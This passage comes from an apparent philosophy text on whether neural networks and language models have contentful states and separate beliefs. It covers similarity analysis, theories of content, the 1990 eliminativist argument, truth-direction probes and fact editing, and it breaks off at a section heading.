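Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed a way to compare such spaces. They show the same stimuli to two networks, measure the distances between the resulting activation vectors within each network, and then correlate the two sets of distances. Suppose that in one network the distance from red to orange is 1, from orange to blue 4, and from red to blue 5. If the corresponding distances in another network are 2, 8 and 10, the correlation is 1. The networks can have different numbers of units, and the method doesn't require matching one network's axes with the other's.

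Laakso and Cottrell tested this on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four codes, as if the networks were species with different eyes. Three codes represented the light's intensity at twelve wavelengths in different ways. The fourth gave only the sample's position in a list ordered by colour, so it still carried some information. They trained five networks on each code, starting from different random weights.

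The correlations were all above 0.87 between networks trained on the same code, and above 0.8 between networks trained on different wavelength codes. Two of the wavelength codes were almost perfectly correlated before any training, so networks trained on those two were likely to be similar anyway. But the third code had a correlation of only about 0.6 with either of the other two, so training seems to have made the networks more alike than their inputs were. The networks that received list numbers matched the others somewhat less well.

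This shows how to compare spaces with different numbers of axes, but not what makes an axis one of colour. A taste network could produce responses to three foods that were 1, 4 and 5 units apart, and those distances would correlate perfectly with the ones in the colour network. Laakso and Cottrell avoid such matches because they label every point with the stimulus that produced it, and they know the stimuli were colours. Fodor and Lepore make the related point that the axes of Churchland's semantic spaces stand for properties such as the width of a nose, while the axes in these experiments stand for the activity of single units. We would need a further argument to show that states with matching positions in a space of unit activity have matching contents.

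Neuroscientists also compare distances because, as *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) describes, it is hard to match each unit of a model with a cell or a small region in a brain scan. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that high scores can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. For instance, if all the animals in a set of test pictures are round and all the tools are long, a system that sorts by shape may match one that sorts animals from tools.

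### The frog's fly detector

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues recorded from fibres that run from a frog's eye to its brain. Some fibres responded best to a small dark object moving across part of the visual field. These fibres did not respond when the researchers moved a photograph of the frog's habitat past the eye. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object and the photograph moved together.

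People came to call such cells fly detectors, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this label relied on knowledge of what frogs eat. The recordings alone fit at least three contents: that there is a fly, that there is food, or that there is something small, dark and moving. Suppose an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog and it snaps. The cell has misrepresented the pellet if it represents flies or food, but not if it represents small, dark, moving things, in which case the frog was just unlucky. The causes inside the frog are the same on all three descriptions.

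### Edge detectors in a network that learned about shading

A network that Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1988 raises a different problem. They trained it to work out a surface's curvature from its shading. They then tested its hidden units with bars and edges, much as physiologists test cells in the visual cortex. Many units responded most strongly to these, so a physiologist would naturally have called them edge detectors. But the network's task involved smoothly shaded surfaces, and detecting edges did not seem to be the units' function.

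The same operation could both find edges and measure shading. Marr's rule for finding edges, which compares the brightness at a point with that of its neighbours, gives 6 and then −6 where the brightness jumps from 2 to 8. On a smoothly shaded row such as 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, it gives 1 each time, which shows how quickly the shading is changing. A cell that follows this rule will therefore respond most to edges even if it is used only to measure shading.

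Lehky and Sejnowski argued that a unit's function depends on its outgoing connections as well as on what excites it. The mistaken label came partly from looking at only half of the internals, and someone who traced the outgoing connections could correct it. In the frog, however, tracing every connection as far as the tongue still leaves open whether the state is about flies, food or small moving things. Even in the network, we know the output units represent curvature only because the researchers trained them to match the curvature of the surfaces.

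### What else we would need to know

Philosophers have proposed several theories of what gives a state its content, and each sends us beyond the internals to a different place.

| Theory | What fixes content | What we need besides the internals | What the frog's cell represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | What the state reliably indicates | What is usually present when the state occurs | Small, dark, moving things |
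| Functional-role | The state's relations to other states | What some of the inputs or outputs stand for | Something to snap at |
| Purpose-based | What evolution, learning or training selected the state for | The system's history | Food, or small, dark, moving things |
| Egan's view | What helps to explain an ability | The surroundings and the question we are asking | Any of these, depending on the question |

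In Fred Dretske's informational theory of 1981, a state carries the information that there is a fly if the probability of a fly, given the state, is 1 under certain background conditions. If flies cause 95 of every 100 responses in a pond, the probability there is 0.95. In a laboratory that uses only pellets, it is 0. The probability of something small, dark and moving might be 1 in both places. The theory gives a definite answer about what the state represents, but it makes mistakes hard to explain, because a state that represents whatever it reliably indicates would seem never to be wrong.

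Fodor tried to account for mistakes by requiring one connection to depend on another. A painted mule can make someone think of a zebra, but only because zebras do. If zebras stopped prompting the thought, painted mules would stop too, but zebras could still prompt it if painted mules did not. Applying this test requires knowing what would happen in situations that may never arise.

Another difficulty for informational theories is that they work best if the senses track properties of the outside world. Kathleen Akins argued in 1996 that the skin's temperature receptors instead respond to how a stimulus affects the skin around them. This is why the same bowl of water can feel warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to one that has been in hot water.

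Functional-role theories need the least information from outside, and their standard example is the word "and". A physical device computes "and" if it gives a true output exactly when both inputs are true. But we have to know which physical state counts as true. Suppose a circuit's output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. The circuit computes "and" if high means true, but it computes "or" if low means true, because its output is then true whenever at least one input is true. Twin Earth is a problem for these theories too, because the doubles' "water" thoughts play the same role in their thinking but are about different liquids.

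Purpose-based theories explain mistakes well, because a state can fail to do what it is for. They also explain, by appeal to history, why Lehky and Sejnowski's units are not edge detectors. But a state's history doesn't always settle what the state represents. Karen Neander holds that a toad's similar cells represent small, dark, moving objects, because their function is to respond to such objects. Ruth Millikan looks at how the toad uses the signal. Snapping helps it survive only when the object is food, so on her view the cells represent food. Purpose-based theories also imply that an exact copy of a person, formed by chance a moment ago, would have no beliefs, because its states were never selected for anything. Many people find that hard to accept, because the copy would take an umbrella when clouds gathered, just as the original would.

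Frances Egan thinks it is a mistake to look for a state's one true content. On her view, a theory of vision explains what a mechanism does by specifying the mathematical function it computes, such as a rule for comparing brightness. "It represents an edge" is a gloss that connects the mathematics with the animal's ability to see. The same mechanism would compute the same function in other surroundings, but a different gloss might be better there. The gloss "fly" could help explain how the frog feeds, and "small, dark, moving thing" could help explain why it snaps at pellets.

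This fits the way scientists use such labels, and it explains why recordings alone never settle which label is right. It also suits an eliminativist about content, since the internal explanation could work without the gloss. But without the gloss, nobody could say that the mechanism helps the animal see edges, which is what the theory was meant to explain. Beliefs are harder to treat this way, because whether the woman believes it will rain doesn't seem to depend on what somebody else wants to explain.

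### What a probe or a labelled feature establishes

The same problem arises in research on language models. Williams and colleagues note that the word "feature" sometimes means a direction in a network's activity and sometimes the property of the input that the direction stands for, such as positive sentiment. The direction is a vehicle and the property is its content, so finding the direction does not by itself show what the content is.

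Researchers often look for vehicles by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a network's activation vectors. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this with working out a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might manage it, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. A successful probe shows that information is present, but researchers have to intervene on the network to find out whether it uses that information.

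Kenneth Li and colleagues did both with Othello-GPT, a network they trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Their probes read from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. To rule out the possibility that the probes might have computed this from a record of the moves, the researchers edited the activations as if a piece had changed colour. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) discusses the results at length.

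Even this did not fully settle what the network represented. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simpler probes worked well when they looked for the pieces of the player about to move rather than for black pieces. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other, so a probe for black pieces can succeed in a network that tracks "mine" and "yours". A closer look at the internals helped researchers choose between these two possible contents, but it could not show that the network represents a board with pieces rather than some other system with the same structure.

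Researchers at Anthropic have labelled features in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the evidence for calling one of them the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, so it doesn't merely track a string of letters. It reached its strongest activity only for this bridge, which counts against the labels "bridge" and "famous landmark". When the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge when answering unrelated questions, including one about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

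These tests rule out many rival labels, but only those that the chosen inputs can separate. An exact replica of the bridge in another city would presumably activate the feature too. On an informational theory, we might say that the feature represents anything that looks like the bridge. Someone who thinks the feature's history matters could answer that it represents the bridge in San Francisco, because that is the bridge described and photographed in the training data.

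### Whether a model's words and states refer to the world

Many language models have learned from text alone, and some critics conclude that nothing in such a model can be about the world. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a brilliant octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns to imitate the islanders' messages but has never seen anything they talk about. Bender and Koller argue that when an islander describes a newly invented catapult, the octopus cannot know what "catapult" refers to.

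Mandelkern and Linzen use Putnam's ideas in reply. Suppose all Luke has heard about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is that he proved arithmetic incomplete. This is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. If Luke repeats the sentence, he is still referring to Peano and saying something false about him, because the name reached Luke through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would not be referring to anyone. A language model's training text comes from people who used words to refer to things, so the model's words may inherit their reference from those people, as Luke's use of the name does from earlier speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved this. They think it depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the words, which may require some minimal intention to use them as others do.

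Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models lack the intentions that meaning requires. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else assumes she means a cricket bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention determines which kind of bat she was talking about. They extend the argument to all words because, in their view, only a speaker's intentions can determine which of the many possible conventions she is following. They think speakers borrow reference from others only in rare cases, such as when someone repeats "bat" without knowing which kind the first speaker meant.

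The example shows that something about the speaker has to determine which meaning applies, but it doesn't show that only a full human intention could do so. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a language model updates its vector for each word using the words around it. The vector for "bat" in a story about caves can therefore differ from the one in a report on cricket, and this difference can affect what the model writes next. The two sides would still have to settle whether that is enough to count as intending one meaning.

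Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider whether a model could produce meaningful text without any intentions of its own, as a library holds meaningful books. They argue that even new combinations of words can inherit meaning from the human writing behind them. New names are harder to explain this way. If a model invents a name for something nobody has written about, there is no earlier use of the name from which it could inherit a reference. One way to explain such cases is to suppose the model has beliefs and intentions after all.

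Others deny that reference matters so much. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend a functional-role view on which much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. We understand "unicorn", for example, although it refers to nothing. But if Putnam was right about Twin Earth, these relations cannot be all there is to the meaning of "water".

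Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, a few examples that matched names for reds with the numbers computers use for colours. It could then predict the numbers for blues. This supports the reply Churchland could make to Fodor and Lepore, that outside causes fix what a few points represent and the relations among the points fix the rest, though here the experimenters supplied the fixed points.

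These arguments about words do not automatically apply to a model's internal states. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only the words a model produces, while Goldstein and Levinstein argue that its activations also represent things. They point out that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the activations, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model. They add that the objection about text fails for models that also learn from images.

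If the chain from the world through human writing gives a model's states their reference, though, no one can tell from the weights alone what the states refer to. Text from Twin Earth that matched ours letter for letter could produce the same weights in a model whose "water" states were about XYZ. This is seldom a problem in practice because researchers know roughly where the training text came from.

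## Do neural networks contain separate beliefs?

Even if we knew what every state of a network was about, the network might not have a separate state for each thing it believed. It could store the fact that cats have fur in the same weights as everything else, so that no part of it was the belief about cats. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs. They took no view on whether it does. They noted that someone who finds it absurd to deny that there are beliefs could instead conclude that human memory doesn't work this way.

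### What folk psychology requires of a belief

Ramsey and colleagues start their argument from three features that folk psychology attributes to beliefs, which they together call propositional modularity. A belief is about something, a person can gain or lose it without gaining or losing others, and it can cause an action or an inference on one occasion and do nothing on another.

Suppose Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He had to know about cars, keys and refrigerators to have this belief, but he can lose it and keep that knowledge.

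The third feature matters most for the argument. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief is enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. In folk psychology, we assume there is a fact about whether he used one belief, the other or both. Similarly, if the woman with the umbrella had also promised to lend it to a friend, we would assume there is a fact about whether she took it because of the rain, the promise or both.

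Older models of memory fit this picture. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node with links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete one node without changing the others. A search for an answer may also finish without reaching the node for "cats have paws".

### A network that stores sixteen propositions

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network that does not fit the idea of separate beliefs. Network A has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 64 weighted connections into the hidden units and 4 into the output unit. Each hidden and output unit also has a bias, a number added to its weighted sum, so the network has 73 adjustable numbers in total.

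Each proposition is a string of sixteen ones and zeros. The first eight stand for an animal and the last eight for a property, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. The network learned ten true propositions, including "Cats have paws" and "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". Back-propagation trained the network by calculating how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusting that weight slightly. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

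The network also gave the right answers to two propositions that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". The codes made this easier, because every fish property in the training set has two ones in its code and every dog or cat property has four or six.

"Dogs have fur" switches on eight of the sixteen inputs. Of the network's 73 parameters, 41 help produce the answer: the weights on connections from those eight inputs, the weights on connections to the output, and the biases. Most of these also help produce other answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no part of the network is the belief that dogs have fur, and that it makes no sense to ask whether that belief played a role in a particular answer.

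They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no identifiable part of it held the extra proposition. But the extra proposition may not have caused these differences, since networks trained separately on the same examples can also differ, as they did with clock arithmetic.

Fodor suggested another way to make the point. Any number of different networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and they may have nothing in common that we can describe in terms of units and weights. In folk psychology, people who believe that dogs have fur form a group we can generalise about, but someone who knew only the weights would see no such group. This is an example of multiple realizability, which philosophers had used to protect psychology from neuroscience, though here it counts against one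 of psychology's categories.

### Replies to the argument

Dennett and others doubted that such a toy network could be scaled up into a model of human memory, which holds hundreds of thousands of propositions. Critics also pointed out that we can tell Henry where the keys are and he will remember, whereas Network A needs retraining to learn anything new. Ramsey and colleagues answered that these objections challenge only the "if" part of their conditional claim. Language models have since greatly weakened both objections, because they store enormous numbers of facts and can use a new one from a prompt without any change to their weights.

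Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins proposed that a belief is a pattern of activity in the hidden units. Each proposition has its own pattern, which for "Dogs have fur" was (21, 75, 73, 12). But a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials while seldom thinking about it, whereas a network like A has only one pattern of activity at a time. Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, as sugar is disposed to dissolve even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these dispositions are not separate causes. They could make no sense of the claim that the disposition for the hotel contributed to Clouseau's inference while the disposition for the train did not.

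Another reply is that the beliefs may be separate in a way that is hard to see. A word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knows the system can still delete just that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering a hidden code like this in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to find one.

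A network with only two weights shows what such a code could be like. Let its answer to a proposition be the weighted sum of two inputs, with a positive answer meaning "true". Proposition *p* has the code (1, 1) and proposition *q* has the code (1, −1). If the network is to answer *a* to *p* and *b* to *q*, its weights must be

w₁ = (a + b)/2 and w₂ = (a − b)/2.

Each weight depends on both answers, so neither stores information about only one proposition. But when the network receives *p*, it computes w₁ + w₂, and *b* cancels out. What the network has stored about *q* therefore has no effect on its answer to *p*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, the weights are (0, 1). To change the answer to *q* alone, we change both weights, to (1, 0), and the answer to *p* is still 1.

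This works because the two codes are at right angles. A third proposition with the code (1, 0) would get the answer (a + b)/2, so changing *b* would change that answer too. Network A is also more complicated than this, and the example does not show that it had separate beliefs. But nobody can tell whether it did by counting the weights that take part in an answer. To find out, someone would have to look for combinations of weights or activities that act separately, and test them by changing them.

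### Four conditions for a belief in a language model

Researchers have begun to do this with language models. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why they look inside. Economists can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. On the other hand, researchers can read and change all of its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet before we call it belief-like:

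- Accuracy: on questions whose answers the model should know, the beliefs we read from the representation are mostly true.
- Coherence: they fit together logically and do not change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading them works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

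Each condition is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. The first is included because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. But for the simple facts that researchers can test, "true" coincides with "accepted by most Westerners" and with "easy to check online", so a probe could be tracking either of those properties instead of truth. Both are also fairly coherent, so requiring coherence doesn't rule them out.

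To illustrate use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that chooses an umbrella over a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. Researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now chooses the newspaper, that is evidence the representation was working as a belief.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions. They trained linear probes on the running vector that each layer of a model updates, and on single attention heads, the components that move information between words. Accuracy was high in large models. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, which supports use. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied material found directions that worked across subjects, which supports uniformity. The results were especially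 good for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as a minimal form of functionalism.

*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions on which any single answer was acceptable, so only inconsistency between answers counted against them. Size alone did not make the models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics made them more consistent but also led to more logical failures.

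None of the four conditions requires a model to be able to change one belief while keeping the rest, so a representation could meet all four and still lack the separateness that the 1990 argument is about.

### The search for a truth direction

Most of this research looks for a truth direction, a direction in the space of activation vectors that separates true statements from false ones. A linear probe learns one weight for each number in the vector and calculates

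probability that the statement is true = σ(w · h),

where h is the activation vector minus the average vector, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The list of weights w is the truth direction.

Early probes for truth failed on negated sentences. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that recognised true statements with high accuracy, but their test sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing. Including some other negated sentences in the training did not help. An earlier method by Collin Burns and colleagues, which looked for a direction in a model's activations along which a statement and its negation have opposite values, also proved fragile.

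Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found clear truth directions in larger models, but the direction for sentences saying that a city is in a country differed from the one for sentences saying that it is not. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained this by proposing two directions. One tracks truth in general, and the other tracks truth but reverses when the sentence contains "not". In simplified form, a statement's position along each might be:

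| Statement | General direction | Reversing direction |
|---|---|---|
| True, without "not" | 1 | 1 |
| False, without "not" | −1 | −1 |
| True, with "not" | 1 | −1 |
| False, with "not" | −1 | 1 |

A probe trained on only the first two rows can use either direction or both. The general direction also classifies negated sentences correctly, while the reversing one gets them all wrong. If the probe adds the two, every negated sentence scores 0, so it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

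Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between these directions varies by layer. They tested four fairly small models, concentrating on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 it systematically got the negated versions backwards. At layer 7 the reversing direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, the one Bürger's team had studied, each accounted for about a third, and in the middle layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. The two directions may therefore be a stage in the model's processing, and many of the failures with "not" may have come from probing layers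 that were too early.

The repair has limits. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that take several steps to check, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" or a claim about exactly how many of five cities are in Germany. Truth directions for these statements appeared later in the model, and a probe trained on simple facts worked poorly on them. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the directions, and could help probes generalize to other factual sentences.

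### One truth direction or several

Other results conflict on how general these directions are. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in the more capable models it covered. In those models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of them and on question answering. But *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that the directions for different kinds of task were nearly at right angles to each other, which seems to contradict Mendozza and Søgaard's finding on uniformity.

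Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose it marks true statements about cities with (1, 0) and false ones with (−1, 0), but marks true statements about sums with (0, 1) and false ones with (0, −1). The two truth directions are at right angles, so a probe trained on one subject cannot separate true from false statements about the other. A probe trained on both can use the direction (1, 1), which gives 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. Its success would not show that the model uses a single marker for truth, because the probe may have combined two separate markers. Researchers would need to find out whether later parts of the model use the two markers in the same way.

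The choice of probe also affects tests of whether a model uses what the probe finds. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes with only two categories, true and false, partly relied on incidental cues. When the researchers used the probes' directions to steer the models, the normalised effect ranged from 0.155 for the least effective direction to 0.439 for the most effective. A weak effect may therefore mean only that the probe found a poor direction. Looking for linear directions at all may also be a mistake. Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, conclude that purely linear descriptions of a model's concepts are often inadequate, and they design their interventions to follow the shape of the model's representations.

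### Changing one stored fact

Even a perfect truth direction would be a marker that could apply to any statement, like a tick beside a sentence, rather than a separate belief. To answer the 1990 argument, researchers also have to show that the statements themselves can change one at a time.

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues developed a way to edit a single fact in a language model. They traced the model's recall of facts largely to its middle layers, as it processes the last word of the subject's name. By changing the weights of one layer, they could make a model answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The model then gave answers consistent with the edit when questions were rephrased, while most of its answers about other subjects stayed the same. The edit resembles the change from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in the two-weight network because it alters weights that many facts share but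 mainly affects one of them.

This is good evidence that separate changes are possible despite shared weights, but weaker evidence about where the original belief was stored. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layers where tracing located a fact were not reliably the best ones to edit. An edit may override a fact stored elsewhere in the model, much as a note on the refrigerator can change what Henry does without changing what he remembers.

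Edits also tend to change too little. If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should also say that someone who wants to climb the tower should travel to Italy. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences in 2023 and found that editing methods often failed to produce them. Researchers have had more success by training a model on many invented documents written as if the new fact were true. The change then often affects answers to questions several steps of reasoning away, though it tends to be fragile if the fact contradicts basic knowledge about the world.

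If a fact stored in a model can change without affecting anything else, it is separate, but it is not much like a belief. Folk psychology allows Henry to learn where the keys are and still search the bedroom, but it does not allow him to fail to use every belief he has in this way. Separateness and coherence are therefore in tension, and a model has beliefs in the ordinary sense only if it has some of each.

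The Clouseau case also requires that one stored fact can contribute to an answer while another does not. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research on Claude 3.5 Haiku that traced the steps between a question and its answer and found that the model combined separately stored facts. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". So it makes sense to ask which fact produced an answer, and an experiment can help to find out. Ramsey and colleagues thought this was impossible for networks like theirs. The experiment does not show that every answer can be traced this clearly. Some of Othello-GPT's skill, for example, seems to come from a patchwork of narrow rules.

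### Whether these states are beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models clearly have internal representations, but that beliefs also require stable dispositions to act. They suggest that a model's weights hold its lasting representations and its activations hold its current ones. This would answer the objection to Cottrell and Cussins, because the pattern of activity would be the current thought and the weights would hold the belief between thoughts.

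They use the same distinction to answer an argument based on the work of Grace Helton, who holds that a state is a belief only if it can change in response to evidence. A model's weights are fixed after training, so the information stored in them seems unable to change. But its activations respond to new information in a prompt, so a model could have current beliefs even if it had no lasting ones.

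The evidence about action is less clear. Coding agents divide a task into parts, run tests and revise their plans when something fails, and this behavior is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and goals. But users set those goals, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and small changes in a prompt can change what they do. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore leave the question open. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a middle position, that models may have real but "lean" beliefs, which lack some of the experience and integration that human beliefs have.

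In 2025 David Chalmers proposed propositional interpretability, a research programme that aims to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions. One of its goals is "thought logging", a running record of everything relevant that a system believes, wants or considers probable. This requires much more than labelling features. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge might show that the bridge is involved in what a model is doing, but not whether the model believes something about it, wants something or is only writing a story.

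Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that internals alone could supply such a record. Their main objection uses Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, where accepting it means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. Someone planning an outdoor wedding may accept that it will rain and hire a tent, though she thinks it will probably stay dry. Beliefs and acceptances both guide action, can concern any subject, and have to be fairly coherent, so a representation that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions could be either. To tell them apart, we have to see what happens when circumstances change. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change, while an acceptance can depend on the stakes.

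Friedman and Duede are right that a probe trained on labelled sentences in one setting cannot make this distinction. But researchers could run the same probe while varying the evidence and the stakes, so the objection is a reason to design better experiments and doesn't show that studying internals is a mistake. Friedman and Duede themselves want to combine internal tools with tests of behaviour in many contexts. They compare this approach with the argument that neuroscientists need careful studies of behaviour to understand the brain.

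Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran something close to the behavioural half of this test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used sixteen prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision under stated costs, betting odds or thresholds. They checked whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to all the prompts.

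Their rule for decisions can be written in terms of odds:

odds of acting = c × (odds of the belief / odds of the threshold)^β,

where c measures any general leaning towards action and β measures how sharply the model responds to its belief. Take c = 1 and β = 3, and suppose the model gives a patient a 60 per cent chance of having the disease, which is odds of 1.5. If the instructions call for a test whenever the chance is above one third (odds of 0.5), the odds that the model orders one are 3³, or 27 to 1. If the threshold is 75 per cent (odds of 3), they fall to 0.5³, or 1 to 8. The belief is the same in both cases, and only the decision changes.

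For the most capable models, the single number predicted answers well. The predictions usually ranked pairs of cases correctly, with scores between 0.8 and 0.95, where chance is 0.5. They were much worse for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. Since the prompts varied the stakes, these results are some evidence that capable models have something more like a belief than an acceptance, at least in these tasks. But they show only that a model behaves as if it had one stable belief about each case, not that it has a separate internal state for that belief.

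### Whose beliefs they would be

If a language model contains beliefs, they may not all belong to the same thing. Smolin and Wilder let models begin reasoning about a case, then split the reasoning into several continuations and measured the beliefs in each. The beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so it can be useful to distinguish the beliefs of one running conversation from those of the underlying model.

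*Fictionalism about Personas* makes the more radical proposal that a chatbot's beliefs are those of a fictional character. Folk psychology predicts chatbots well, and people often explain this by saying that the model takes on a persona, such as a helpful assistant. Realists about personas say that the model really has the persona's mental states, and simulationists say that it simulates the persona. Fictionalists say that the model produces the assistant as a novelist produces a detective, so the assistant believes that Paris is in France only in the sense that the detective believes that the butler is lying.

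This would explain why we can predict what an assistant will write from its supposed beliefs, since good fiction is consistent too. The model's internals still matter, because a novelist needs beliefs of her own to write a convincing character. A model that writes about a man who is sure it is sunny, in a story where it is raining, has to keep track of both the man's opinion and the weather. A researcher who finds a truth direction should therefore check whether it follows the weather or the man's opinion. If it follows the weather even when the man is wrong, it represents something that the model tracks and the man does not believe. If it follows his opinion, it is poor evidence about what the model itself takes to be true.

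### How far this answers the 1990 argument

Ramsey and colleagues' conditional covers only networks in which information is widely distributed, the hidden units have no clear meaning, and the model is meant as a theory of psychology, not of the brain's hardware. In 1990 it was natural to expect the first two conditions to occur together in any large network trained by back-propagation. In language models they don't, because the same weights store many facts, yet researchers have found directions and features that have a fairly clear meaning and change the output in the expected way.

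The conditional could still be true, but it now applies to fewer networks than it seemed to. Language models only partly have the three features of propositional modularity. Many of their states seem to be about something, some stored facts can change with little effect on others, and in some cases we can tell which fact produced an answer. Whether these states count as beliefs depends on how much we require of a belief. Lycan would call almost any inner state a belief if it carries information and does roughly the right job. Ramsey and colleagues think this is too lenient, but they admit that where to draw the line is a judgement call.

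The results tell us less about brains, because the 1990 argument applies to people only if human memory works like Network A, and no experiment on a language model can show whether it does. But language models do show that we cannot infer that a system lacks separate beliefs from the fact that each connection helps to store many things. Evidence that every synapse takes part in many memories would therefore not be enough to eliminate beliefs.

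In the closest thing to a fact edit in a brain, researchers killed a selected group of neurons in mice, and the mice permanently lost their fear of a tone. This suggests that a particular memory can depend on particular cells. A stricter test would be to teach an animal several similar things, remove one and check that the others remained. Even then, a mouse's fear of a tone is much simpler than Clouseau's belief about the train, and nobody can yet record from a person's neurons and trace which of her beliefs led to a conclusion.

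## How far does knowing the mechanism explain behaviour?

Suppose neuroscientists could record every neuron in the brain of the woman with the umbrella. They would have a complete record of what led her to take it, but they might still be unable to explain it. "Explaining behaviour" can mean at least four achievements:

- Simulation: building a copy that behaves as the original does.
- Prediction: saying correctly what the system will do in new conditions.
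- Control: changing the system so that it does what we choose.
- Understanding: knowing what the parts do and how they work together, well enough to say why the system does one thing and not another.

We can simulate, predict, control or understand a system without being able to do the other three. Anyone who copies the weights of a language model can simulate it exactly and understand nothing about it. Astronomers can predict an eclipse but can't control it, and doctors controlled pain with aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Reduction requires understanding because it should explain why a psychological theory is true, and we could simulate a brain perfectly and still not understand it.

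### A microprocessor studied like a brain

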